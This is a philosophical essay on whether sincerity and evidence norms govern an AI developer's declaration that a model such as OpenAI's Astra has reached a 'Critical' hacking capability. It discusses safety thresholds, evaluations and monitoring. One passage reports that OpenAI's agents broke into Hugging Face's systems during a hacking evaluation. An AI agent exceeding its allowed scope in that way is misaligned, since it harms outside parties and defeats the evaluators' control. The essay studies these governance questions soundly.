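# Whether sincerity norms for assertion can govern declarations that an AI model is dangerous

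## What a capability designation is and why its sincerity is in question

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), the company wrote that it now believed Astra met the threshold for that level, and called it "the first model we are designating at this level".

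The September decision is an example of a capability designation, which is a developer's official decision that a model counts as having reached a dangerous-capability threshold in the developer's own safety policy. The policy then obliges the developer to add safeguards, and sometimes to delay a release or stop work on the model. Few people outside the company can run the relevant tests on an unreleased model, so the public takes a designation, or the lack of one, largely on trust. It therefore matters what would have made either of OpenAI's statements dishonest.

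The August statement is easier to assess. It describes what OpenAI's evidence could and could not exclude. It would have been dishonest if the company's evaluators had in fact excluded the capability, or if they had already concluded that Astra had it and chose the weaker wording to buy time. The September statement both reports a belief and designates the model. The report, "we now believe", is a lie if nobody at OpenAI with a say in the matter held that belief. But suppose OpenAI's leaders privately doubted that Astra was so capable and designated it anyway. Astra would still have been a Critical model under the policy, with every obligation that follows, and it is not obvious what the designation would have been insincere about.

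### Thresholds and what they trigger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specific harmful task, such as breaking into a well-defended computer system or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A threshold is a level of capability, defined in advance, at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

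OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

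The two levels impose quite different requirements. At High, OpenAI must secure the model against theft, guard against misuse before releasing it, and, for cybersecurity, guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. At Critical, OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

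OpenAI's tests come in two forms. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, and the company sets in advance a score that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. "Deep dives" are slower checks on those results, such as human experts trying to draw out the capability or studies by outside evaluators. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because better ways of drawing out a model's abilities keep appearing.

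No single score determines whether a model has reached a threshold. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried about contamination (the test material may have been in the training data) and built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Under the framework, the determination that a model has reached a threshold draws on such results and also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to meet Californian and European law, says that some evaluations can help show that a model falls short of a threshold, but that a high score on them does not show that the model has reached it.

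That asymmetry leaves a wide range of test results that neither establish that a model has a dangerous capability nor rule it out. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Such a decision is a precautionary designation. The August announcement comes close, since it triggered new safeguards without any finding that Astra had the capability, although OpenAI did not use the word "designating" until September. Amazon's policy, as METR quotes it, instead requires safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, so a developer bound by that wording could have had OpenAI's August evidence and not yet been required to add safeguards.

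In the opposite case, a developer withholds a designation even though its evidence may call for one. Outsiders see no designation, just as they would if the model were not dangerous.

### Who holds the authority

Under the Preparedness Framework, the results of the automated tests go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff from several parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. The framework does not list "cannot rule out" as an option. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the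 board can reverse them.

Under OpenAI's framework, an advisory group weighs the evidence and leadership makes "all final decisions", and they may not believe the same thing. The framework does not settle whose belief would count as OpenAI's if the group were convinced that a model was Critical and the chief executive were not. The group's task is to "determine" whether the model has crossed a threshold, and that verb can mean either finding out or deciding. A chemist determines the acidity of a sample by finding out what it already is, while a court determines who gets custody of a child by deciding the matter. A capability determination seems to involve some of each, and much of the difficulty about sincerity comes from that mixture.

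Accounts differ on who now prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported that in late July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and spread the work across other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

The framework may soon change. Version 2 dates from April 2025. On August 18, 2026, between its two statements on Astra, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the document, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The new version does not appear to have come out by mid-November. The posts in OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom from October 7 to November 9 include a revised statement of how its models should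 behave but no new framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released on November 17, keeps the same three areas and two levels.

The delay is awkward because in the 2025 text OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. When one did, the company applied the old definition almost word for word. That is better than changing the definition just before a model meets it, but OpenAI still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold that it wrote and can rewrite.

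### Assertions, declarations and their norms

Philosophers of language distinguish assertions from declarations, and both matter for designations. An assertion presents something as true. If a neighbour tells you that the last bus has gone, she is making an assertion, and her words don't affect whether it has gone. A declaration makes something true when a person with the right authority performs it. When a manager tells an employee "you are fired", those words end her employment, even if the manager thinks she is the best worker in the building.

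Some declarations also make a factual claim. When an umpire calls a batter out, the call ends the batter's turn and also purports to report what happened on the field. John Searle, whose classification of speech acts is the usual starting point, put such declarations in a separate category, and they can be called "assertive declarations".

Norms govern assertion, but philosophers disagree about which one is basic. The sincerity norm is the rule that one should say only what one believes. A friend who praises your cooking while thinking it awful breaks this rule, even if the food is excellent, because she doesn't believe what she says. The stricter knowledge norm is the rule that one should assert only what one knows. Suppose someone tells you flatly, before the draw, that your lottery ticket has lost. He believes it and is very probably right, yet it seems he shouldn't have said it, because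 he doesn't know it. The evidential norm is the rule that one should say only what one's evidence adequately supports. A shop assistant who tells you that a coat is waterproof satisfies this norm if he has read the maker's label, even if the label later proves wrong. He breaks it if he is only guessing, however firmly he believes his guess.

A developer can likewise satisfy one of these norms without satisfying another. An evaluator could sincerely believe that a model is safe because she badly wants to ship it, and so satisfy the sincerity norm on very thin evidence. Another could have strong evidence that a model is dangerous and still not believe it. If the knowledge norm requires knowing whether the model has the capability, it would be hard for anyone to meet when OpenAI's tests neither confirm the capability nor rule it out. A developer in that position can know only that its tests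 have not ruled it out, which is all the August statement claimed.

### The puzzle

Put together, these definitions produce an argument with an uncomfortable conclusion.

1. Sincerity norms govern only speech that expresses a belief.
2. A declaration rests on the speaker's authority and expresses no belief.
3. A capability designation is a declaration.
4. So sincerity norms do not govern capability designations.

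The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the word "only" in the first line. Without it, sincerity norms might apply to some acts that express no belief. The conclusion also exempts only the decision whether to designate. Sincerity norms still apply to plain assertions, so a company may not lie about test scores or write "we believe" when it does not. Two days after the designation, OpenAI described Astra in its *Safety overview* (2026) as "our first model to reach the Critical level". That sentence doesn't mention believing or designating, and it too is open to the ordinary charge of dishonesty. A developer that kept its factual claims to a minimum when designating a model, or declining to, would have very little to be insincere about.

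One can run the same argument with knowledge or evidence in place of sincerity, but I would expect it to be weaker for evidence.

A referee who awards a penalty with his back to the play does wrong, whether or not the award expresses a belief, because people expect both decisions and statements to have grounds.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. Speech-act theory tests the second premise, and what follows from the third if a designation is more like the umpire's call than the manager's dismissal. The philosophical dispute over belief, knowledge and evidence tests the first, since it concerns what these norms attach to and why. Experiments on how people judge assertions, verdicts and false reports can show whether the first two premises fit ordinary practice. Legal requirements challenge the second premise where officials who plainly have the authority to decide must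 still make honest, supported findings. The third depends on what developers have done when they designated models, and on whether they presented the result as a finding or a choice. The argument does not apply to a withheld designation, because the developer has performed no speech act for a norm to govern.

The answer matters more than it would for most speech because liars usually gain by being believed, while a developer that designates its own model takes on burdens. After August 7 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and it extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and on August 18 its largest planned training run of the kind was still on hold. Some of this was a response to an incident in which OpenAI's agents,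 during a hacking evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rather than to the finding about Astra. Even so, the burdens of designation give a developer a fairly clear incentive to say nothing.

This makes a designation that goes against the developer's interests somewhat easier to believe, as such admissions usually are, though a company may also like the publicity of having built the first model at a Critical level. It also makes the absence of a designation harder to believe. Suppose a developer's leaders privately think that a model has crossed the threshold, but they leave it undesignated to protect a launch date and publish nothing false about the tests. If the argument is sound, they have broken no norm of sincerity. Critics could still accuse them of recklessness or of breaching their own policy, but the second charge is hard to support when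 the policy relies on "holistic judgment", unless that judgment must be honest.

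## Speech-act theory on whether a declaration can be insincere

The idea that a declaration expresses no belief goes back to Searle's 1975 paper *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, which classified the things people do in speaking, such as asserting, ordering and promising. Searle exempted some declarations, and these look much like capability designations.

Searle listed twelve ways in which speech acts can differ, and based his classification mostly on their purpose, their direction of fit and the state of mind they express. The purpose of an order is to get someone to do something, while the purpose of a description is to represent how something is. Direction of fit concerns whether the words have to match the world or the world has to match the words. Searle explains it with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with his wife's shopping list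 while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. They leave with identical lists. If the lists say bacon but the man took pork chops, the detective can correct his mistake by changing the word on his list. The shopper can't, because his shopping was supposed to match the list. Assertions work like the detective's list, and orders and promises like the shopper's.

A person who asserts something expresses a belief, a person who promises expresses an intention, and a person who apologises expresses regret. A speaker can express a belief without having it, as a liar does, which is why it sounds odd to say "I state that it is raining, but I don't believe it". Searle calls the expressed state the act's "sincerity condition", and a speaker who lacks that state is insincere. In Searle's terms, then, a declaration can be insincere only if performing it expresses a state of mind.

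### Searle's two kinds of declaration

Searle's examples of declarations include "I resign", "You're fired" and "War is hereby declared". Nearly all declarations depend on an institution, such as a company or a state.

In Searle's notation, an ordinary declaration has four parts: D for the purpose of declaring, a double-headed arrow because the same act makes the words fit the world and the world fit the words, a null sign where the state of mind would go, and p for the content. The null sign is the formal version of the claim that a declaration cannot be insincere. An assertion has a downward arrow, because its words must match the world, and a B for belief in place of the null sign.

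Searle gives the declarations of judges and umpires their own formula. It adds the downward arrow he uses for assertions, which means that the words must fit the world, and a B for the speaker's belief. He thinks institutions need such declarations because someone with authority has to settle whether the runner was out or the defendant did it before the game can go on or anyone knows whether to release the prisoner. But "you are guilty" also makes a factual claim that can be checked against what happened. Searle therefore says that the judge, the jury and the umpire "can, logically speaking, lie", while someone who declares war or nominates a candidate cannot.

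Searle spends only a couple of sentences on this, and later work on lying offers little direct support. Marsili (2020), in *Lying, speech acts, and commitment*, concluded that swearing and guaranteeing can be lies, while conjecturing and commanding can at most mislead. Marsili left declarations out because intuitions about them are not clear enough to test a definition against. That seems right for christening a ship, but too cautious for a bribed umpire who calls a runner out after seeing him reach the base safely. The umpire has misreported what he saw, and he was bribed to do so because he had the authority to make the call.

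### Austin on findings and powers

Searle was revising a scheme from J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin's scheme is in one way more useful here, because it separates "verdictives" from "exercitives". A verdictive delivers a finding, based on evidence or reasons, about something that is hard to be certain of, as a jury or an umpire does. An exercitive uses a power, such as the power to appoint, dismiss, veto or pardon. Assessing the damages in a lawsuit is a verdictive, and awarding them is an exercitive. Similarly, "It is yours" delivers a finding about who owns a thing, while "You shall have it" hands it over.

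Verdicts and official acts often go together. Austin notes that an official act such as an award rests on a verdict, and that a verdict can have official effects of its own, as when a jury's finding makes the accused a convicted felon. The finding is still meant to be right on the evidence. OpenAI's word "determine" likewise combines finding out and deciding.

Austin also had a wider notion of insincerity than Searle. Some procedures are meant for people who have certain thoughts or intentions. Someone who carries out such a procedure without having those thoughts or intentions performs the act insincerely, though the act still counts. One of his examples is a person who says "I find him not guilty" while believing the man is guilty. The acquittal stands, but Austin sees an obvious parallel with lying. Another example is "I declare war", said by someone who does not intend to fight.

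Austin and Searle appear to disagree on the second example. They could both be right about lying, because a declaration of war makes no factual claim for the speaker to disbelieve. But Searle's null sign leaves out intentions as well as beliefs, and Austin has the better case on intentions. Suppose a government declares war to satisfy an ally but has already decided to keep its troops in barracks. The country is legally at war, but the declaration is still hollow. *How to Do Things Without Words*, a later paper on how declarations bring about change, helps explain why. It argues that a declaration typically works because the speaker signals a commitment to act in a way that changes other people's incentives, so a government with no plan to fight is giving a false signal.

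If a developer designates a model as Critical to reassure a regulator but does not intend to apply the safeguards, the designation is insincere whatever the developer believes about the model. This is true even if the designation is more like "you're fired" than "you're out", which limits how far a developer can use the puzzle about insincere declarations as an excuse.

Austin points out that a verdict given in good faith can still be bad, as when a jury's verdict is unjustified or an umpire's is incorrect. Philosophers who argue over belief, knowledge and evidence disagree about how serious such failures are.

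### The scorer and the score

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that an official's ruling can be final and still be wrong. He was replying to sceptics who held that the law is simply whatever the courts say it is. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a conference paper on judicial decisions, takes its title from his answer. In Hart's example, the players in a game cannot challenge the official scorer's rulings, and in that sense "the score is what the scorer says it is". But the scorer has a duty to apply the game's scoring rule as well as he can, so he can get the score wrong even though his ruling stands.

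Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses. He thought people might find some amusement in it if the scorer chose with some regularity, but said it would be a different game.

The contrast matters for sincerity because a scorer can misreport a score only if it exists apart from his choice. In a game of scorer's discretion, he could be capricious or corrupt, but he could not lie about the score. OpenAI's framework has a scoring rule, though one with vague edges, because it defines Critical by what a model can do to hardened computer systems. The framework may look somewhat like scorer's discretion because it uses "holistic judgment" and gives leadership the final say, but vague edges do not by themselves make it that game. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* observes that Hart accepted that judges have some discretion,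 and even make rules at the margins, but denied that adjudication was scorer's discretion. A developer would come much closer to scorer's discretion by rewriting the definition after seeing a model's test results.

### Ruiter's paradox

*Final But Not Infallible* describes a problem with Searle's account of the judge, which the legal theorist D. W. P. Ruiter identified in 1993. The problem arises when a judge rules that X is guilty but, according to the law, X is not.

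1. The ruling is a declaration, so it brings it about that X is guilty.
2. The ruling is also an assertion, which is true if X is guilty.
3. X is now guilty, by the first step, so the assertion is true.

On this reasoning, no final verdict could be false. An equally bad consequence is that Searle's lying judge would be impossible. A judge who knows how verdicts work would know that her words were about to come true, so she could not disbelieve them as she spoke.

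Marsili rejects the conclusion of a similar argument about oaths, that no perjurer lies. On that argument, "I swear that I saw the defendant" only describes the act of swearing, so the speaker makes it true by saying it. Marsili objects partly because someone who swears to a thing takes on more responsibility for it than someone who merely says it, so it would be strange if swearing were a way to avoid the charge of lying. The same should hold for official rulings. If a bare remark that a man is guilty can be a lie, it would be odd if a judge could not lie by saying the same words in a ruling that can send him to prison.

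This gives a reason to reject the paradox's conclusion but does not locate the mistake. Ruiter's own solution distinguishes an institutional world from the "surrounding world of utterance". The false verdict creates the institutional fact that X is guilty but fails as an assertion in the surrounding world. *Final But Not Infallible* finds this distinction too general and not very clear, and instead divides a trial into two discussions. In the discussion between the parties, the judge's ruling is a declaration that settles the dispute. In the discussion between the judge and anyone who doubts the ruling, the judge asserts that it is right and has to defend it with reasons. A false assertion may be a ground for overturning the verdict, but the verdict holds until someone overturns it.

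In both solutions, "guilty" can mean either having committed the offence or standing convicted of it. The verdict makes X stand convicted and asserts that X committed the offence. The paradox reaches its third step only by swapping one sense for the other.

A practical advantage of the 1998 solution is that one can usually tell whether a challenge is aimed at a ruling's factual claim or at the status it confers. If the accused pleads self-defence, the judge has to show that he intended to kill. If he denies that the court has jurisdiction, the judge has to show something else, such as that the killing took place in London. People could challenge OpenAI's designation of Astra in the same two ways. They might object that the company's leadership never approved it, which would be a reason to doubt that Astra has Critical status under the policy. Or they might object that Astra cannot break into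 hardened systems, which would not change its status but would make the company's claim false.

### What a judge has to believe

Searle's formula for rulings requires a judge who finds the accused guilty to believe that he is guilty. Ho (2025), in *Should We Be Convicting People We Don't Believe to Be Guilty?*, argues that the law instead requires the judge to decide whether one would be justified in believing the accused guilty, given the evidence before the court and the legal limits on its use. A judge who has learned of a confession that the rules of evidence exclude may therefore be certain that the accused is guilty and still have to acquit him.

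If Ho is right, Austin's example of an insincere acquittal leaves out a necessary detail. A person who says "I acquit" while believing the accused guilty may be honest, provided she thinks the admissible evidence is insufficient. She would be insincere if she thought the evidence was sufficient and acquitted him anyway. On this view a ruling still has a sincerity condition, but it requires a belief about the strength of the evidence rather than about what the accused did.

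This difference determines whether OpenAI's leaders were insincere in the example where they privately doubted that Astra was so capable but designated it anyway. If "Astra meets the threshold" expresses their own belief about Astra, they were insincere. If it expresses a judgement about what the evidence would justify anyone in believing, they could have set a private hunch aside and designated the model honestly, much as a judge might. OpenAI's documents support both readings. The framework refers to judgment based on "the totality of available evidence", which sounds like Ho's judge, whereas the September announcement said "we now believe", which commits the company to the stricter standard of holding the belief itself.

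### Three wordings

After testing a model, a developer might publish any of three sentences: "the model meets the threshold", "we are treating the model as meeting it" or "we cannot rule it out". The developer would be making a different claim with each, though all three may lead to the same safeguards.

An evaluator who writes "The model meets the threshold" in an internal report is simply asserting that the model has the capability. When leadership publishes the same sentence as the decision that the policy calls for, it is an assertive declaration, because it both makes that claim and gives the model its official status. Leaders who publish it while thinking the model lacks the capability are lying, at least if the sentence expresses their own belief. Leaders who have no idea either way are not lying under the definitions that Marsili reviews, which require the speaker to believe that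 the content is false. They are still insincere by Searle's standard, because they express a belief they do not have. Leaders may be tempted to do this more often than to lie, since the tests are often inconclusive.

The negative version, "the model does not meet the threshold", works the same way but is ambiguous in the way an acquittal is. It may mean that the model lacks the capability or only that the tests did not show it. An honest developer would make clear which it meant.

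"We are treating the model as meeting it" gives the model a status under the policy and describes how the company is behaving towards the model, but makes no claim about what the model can do. The description can be a lie if the company knows it is not applying the safeguards, and the decision can be insincere in Austin's sense if the company does not intend to apply them. A developer cannot use this sentence to lie about the capability itself, but can use it to mislead without saying anything false. Leaders who are already convinced that the model has the capability might choose "treating as" because it sounds like an excess of caution.

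"We cannot rule it out" is an assertion about the developer's evidence, not a conjecture that the model has the capability, and it can be a lie in a way that a conjecture cannot. It gives the model no status unless the policy attaches one to it. OpenAI's August statement would have been a lie if the company knew that its evaluators had excluded the capability. If the evaluators had instead concluded that Astra did have it, the statement would have been literally true but badly misleading, as when a doctor holding an X-ray that shows a fracture tells the patient she can't rule one out. A developer that has hardly tested its model can also say the same words truthfully, without violating a sincerity norm.

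Many announcements use a verb such as "designate", which fits both of the first two wordings. Court rulings can be ambiguous in a similar way. In *Adjudication and the Law*, Endicott (2007) points out that "We hold that the defendant is liable" does not specify whether the judges are enforcing an existing liability or imposing a new one, and that the judges' intentions may be just as unspecific. He thinks they can usually leave the matter open without injustice. This is harder to justify for designations. A defendant owes the money on either reading, but a hospital's security team needs to know whether the developer has found that its model can break into hardened systems or has merely decided to be cautious.

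When it does matter, Endicott would ask which reasons the legal system had already committed the court to act on before the court decided. One can ask the same about a safety policy. If the policy already provides that a capability counts as crossing the threshold when it cannot be ruled out, a developer that treats the model as crossing it is applying its own rule. OpenAI's framework does not list "cannot rule out" among the findings its advisory group can make, so a precautionary designation under that framework looks more like a burden that leadership chose to accept.

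### Designation as a pure decision

Someone who wants to keep the puzzle's conclusion can give it up for declarations that a model meets the threshold and defend it only for declarations that the model will be treated as meeting it. Suppose a developer announces only that it will apply its Critical safeguards to a model from Monday. On this view, the developer has made a decision without expressing a belief that it might not hold. Similarly, a harbour master who closes a harbour ahead of a storm doesn't claim that the storm will arrive, and nobody calls him a liar if the storm heads out to sea.

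This is correct as far as belief in the capability goes. Ho discusses a comparable arrangement in law, using the example of a presumption of drug trafficking. In exceptional circumstances, such a presumption requires a court to convict even though it has found that believing the accused guilty would not be justified. Ho finds this unsettling because the court's actual reason for convicting falls short of the reason that would warrant a conviction. But a judge who states openly that the conviction rests on a presumption has not lied. A precautionary designation has much the same structure and is easier to accept, since most of the burden falls on the developer that chose it.

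The objection leaves out the reasons that usually accompany such a decision. A harbour master who says he is closing the harbour because of a storm warning asserts that there is a warning. A developer that treats its model as Critical because it "cannot rule out" the capability asserts something about its evidence, and that assertion can be a lie even though a decision follows from it. Legal theorists have often looked for a judge's sincerity in the stated reasons too. Smith (2009) writes in *The Rhetoric of Justification* that people suppose a judge is sincere when the written justification contains the true grounds of the decision.

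Smith complicates this with a case from 2000, in which a man sought compensation from a Dutch shipyard for an illness caused by asbestos. He had been exposed there more than thirty years earlier, and the civil code barred such claims after thirty years. The Dutch Supreme Court held that courts could depart from the limit in exceptional cases, and listed seven circumstances to weigh, including the employer's degree of blame and whether it could still defend itself. On Smith's reading, the judges first saw what result would be fair and then found a legal argument to support it. He does not conclude that they were insincere, because a judge's sense of the right outcome also affects how she reads the law, and she may honestly believe that the law requires that outcome.

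A developer's leaders might, in the same way, decide on the safeguards first and ask their staff to write up the reasons afterwards. This does not prove bad faith, because sincerity depends on whether the people who approve the announcement believe the grounds it gives. The case is harder when the stated ground is true but played no part in the decision. For example, the developer may really be unable to rule out the capability, but have restricted the model because it was short of computing power. The announcement then describes the evidence accurately but gives a false reason for the restriction. Courts call this a pretext, and they have much more experience than philosophers in detecting it.

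The reply about stated grounds applies only when a developer states its grounds, and nothing in speech-act theory obliges it to. In *Final But Not Infallible*, the judge makes an assertion as well as a declaration largely because the legal system requires judges to justify their decisions to the parties. If neither its policy nor national law required reasons, a developer could publish a decision to treat a model as Critical without giving any. The decision would be sincere by Searle's and Austin's standards if the developer meant to apply the safeguards. It could still mislead, because the definition of Critical is public and readers would naturally infer that the developer had seen signs of the capability. A developer that wanted the publicity could leave that inference uncorrected.

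## Philosophical arguments over belief, knowledge and evidence as the standard

A developer that has barely tested a model can announce a decision about it sincerely and still seem to have done something wrong. Since the 1990s, philosophers have debated how good a speaker's grounds must be before she may assert something, and part of that debate also applies to official decisions.

### Williamson's case for knowledge

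In 1996 the philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed that one must assert only what one knows. He thinks this rule is part of what assertion is, just as the rule that bishops move diagonally is part of chess. People who break the rule still make an assertion, as a cheat can still be playing the game. In *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, Greenberg sets out Williamson's three arguments and then tries to show that they support a different conclusion.

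The first argument concerns lottery tickets. Nobody should flatly say that a ticket has lost before the result is announced, even if it has. A rule that required only truth could not explain what is wrong with saying this when it is true. Williamson argues that the speaker does not know the ticket has lost, because odds alone, however long, do not give knowledge.

Williamson's next argument starts from the absurd-sounding sentence "The last bus has gone, but I don't know that it has." The sentence could easily be true, and a speaker could have good evidence for it. Williamson explains the absurdity by showing that nobody could know that the sentence is true.

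1. Suppose that someone knows the whole sentence.
2. She then knows its first half, that the last bus has gone.
3. Its second half, that she does not know this, is therefore false.
4. Nobody can know something false, so she does not know the whole sentence after all.

If people must assert only what they know, nobody may ever assert that sentence, which fits how odd it sounds.

Williamson also points to how people challenge assertions. "How do you know?" is a normal reply, and it presupposes that the speaker does know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* lists blunter replies, such as "do you know that?" and "you don't know that!", which also make sense if speakers ought to know what they assert.

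Williamson compares asserting something without knowing it to giving an order without the authority to give it. OpenAI's policy gives its leadership the power to designate a model regardless of test results. On Williamson's view, that power does not entitle anyone to assert that the model meets the threshold without knowing that it does.

Critics mostly object that knowledge is too strict a standard. A coach who says "we'll win on Saturday" doesn't know it, but few people would criticize her for saying it. Matthew Weiner uses predictions to argue that an assertion only has to be true, while Jonathan Kvanvig asks for justified belief. Jason Stanley argues for a stricter standard, certainty, since "the bus has gone, but I'm not certain that it has" sounds bad too. Sanford Goldberg argues that the standard varies with what speaker and audience can reasonably expect of each other.

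Jennifer Lackey thinks a speaker can properly assert a claim that is reasonable to believe, whether or not the speaker believes it. Her best-known example is Stella, a teacher whose religious faith keeps her from believing in evolution. Stella teaches it anyway because she recognises that the evidence supports it and thinks her job is to teach what the evidence supports. If Stella does nothing wrong, neither knowledge nor belief is necessary for proper assertion.

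Defenders of the knowledge norm say that a speaker who had good evidence but was wrong has broken the rule but has an excuse. Frigerio, in *A Speech-Act Perspective on the Rules of Assertion*, instead separates two ways an assertion can be defective. The speaker's grounds may be poor, or what she says may be false, and she is responsible only for the poor grounds. Frigerio finds the same two faults in other speech acts. If OpenAI's evaluators did careful work and Astra later turned out to be less capable than they thought, the designation would have been mistaken, but nobody could fairly blame them. When the aim is to judge people's conduct, that favours a standard based on evidence over one that requires truth.

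The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* reports Peter Pagin's objection to the comparison with chess. Pagin points out that chess players settle a disagreement about the rules by looking them up, while philosophers who disagree about assertion appeal to how sentences sound. Safety policies are more like chess in this respect, because a developer can write down whether its findings require belief, knowledge or some amount of evidence, though OpenAI's "holistic judgment" does not specify which.

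### From assertion to official decisions

There is a tempting shortcut from a duty of sincerity to a duty about evidence. Frank Hindriks and Kent Bach each argued roughly as follows:

1. One must believe only what one knows.
2. One must assert only what one believes.
3. So one must assert only what one knows.

Brian Ball objected that "must" changes meaning between the first two lines. It concerns good thinking in the first and honesty in the second, so the third line does not follow in either sense without a further assumption connecting them. Greenberg agrees. Leaders who say only what they believe are honest, but only a separate duty would require them to test the model before forming a belief about it.

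A more careful argument uses Searle's sincerity conditions, the states of mind that different speech acts express. In *Normative accounts of assertion*, Marsili defends a theory of assertion built on Searle's. As reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument is that any norm that governs assertion plausibly governs every speech act whose sincerity condition is at least as strong. A flatmate who says "I ate all your biscuits" expresses the belief that he ate them. He expresses the same belief if he says "I admit that I ate all your biscuits" or swears that he did, so he needs grounds at least as good as those he needs for the plain assertion.

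Whether this argument applies to a designation depends on the wording. A developer that declares "the model meets the threshold" expresses a belief, and so is subject to whatever norm governs assertion. The argument does not apply to "we are treating the model as meeting the threshold", because that expresses no belief about the model's capability.

A sincerity norm for assertion may apply to promises that accompany a decision to keep a model offline. Marsili's *Lying by promising* argues that a person who promises to do something can thereby assert that she will do it. A developer that promises to keep a model offline may then be asserting that the model will stay offline, but it is not asserting anything about what the model can do.

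Greenberg's argument avoids the question of wording, because he thinks assertion has no special norm to pass on. He argues that a speaker who sincerely asserts something acts partly on the belief that it is true. If you tell a tourist that the station is round the corner, nobody can make sense of what you did without mentioning your belief that it is. He also holds that people should not act on beliefs that fall short of whatever standard action requires. These two points are enough to explain why you shouldn't give directions on a guess. Greenberg leaves open whether the standard is truth, justification or knowledge, since any of them would fit the general rule about action.

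One of Greenberg's main examples is an official act. In April 2017 the British prime minister, Theresa May, called an early election to gain a larger majority before negotiating the country's departure from the European Union, and lost the majority she had. A critic could attack her aim by saying that she didn't need a larger majority, or could say that she lacked sufficient evidence that she would win one. The second criticism is about what she did as well as what she thought, because a voter who merely overrated her chances would have done no harm. Greenberg compares this to the law of negligence, under which people are liable for acting on unreasonable beliefs but not for simply holding them.

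The complaint against May is fair even though calling an election expresses no belief about who will win it. So Greenberg's rule applies directly to declarations whenever someone acts for a reason based on a belief, as leaders normally do when they designate a model. Even if the puzzle's first premise is true of sincerity, a parallel premise about evidence looks false, so a developer cannot use the puzzle to excuse a designation based on a guess.

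Several philosophers deny that assertion and action share a standard. Jessica Brown gives the example of Sally, who has checked the timetable and believes that the next train is an express. She only mildly prefers an express, so her grounds are good enough for her to board. A stranger then tells her that it is crucial for him to catch an express, and her grounds no longer seem good enough to tell him that the next train is one. Greenberg replies that boarding the train and advising the stranger are separate actions, and that more depends on the second. Similarly, a test result may justify extra monitoring inside an AI company without justifying a public statement that the model can break into hospital networks, if hospitals would respond by shutting systems down.

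Brown also argues that different speech acts need different grounds, and that swearing to something requires more than saying it. Greenberg imagines a boy with a history of lying who swears that a wolf is coming because he wants the townsfolk to believe him this time. The boy is no surer than if he had merely said so. On Greenberg's view, swearing gives the audience a greater right to complain if the claim is false, but does not require better evidence. This seems to describe official findings well too. An evaluator's remark over lunch and the company's published designation may rest on the same tests, but outsiders have a much greater right to complain if the designation is wrong.

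The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case against a shared standard for action and assertion as compelling, so Greenberg has not settled the question about assertion. But critics who think the two have different standards can still accept that some standard applies to action, which is enough for designations.

Greenberg deliberately leaves lies out of his account. If someone says "my ticket didn't win" to get rid of a person demanding the ticket, any wrong she does is deception, not a failure to check her facts. His rule is therefore of limited use against pretexts. A developer that restricts a model to save computing power, but cites the danger, may have a well-founded belief about its computing power. It would then satisfy the rule about evidence while deceiving the public, so a combined norm needs a separate requirement of sincerity.

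### Belief and acceptance in verdicts

Verdicts are the best-studied assertive declarations, and philosophers disagree about whether the people who give them must believe them. *Should a Jury Say What It Believes or What It Accepts?* (Cohen 1991) contrasts belief with acceptance. People cannot simply choose what to believe, but they can choose to accept a proposition, which means using it as a premise in their decisions whether or not they believe it. In words that Ho quotes, acceptance is "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" that something is so. A barrister can accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent while privately thinking that he is guilty. Cohen thought that acceptance better described a judge's state of mind when deciding on a verdict.

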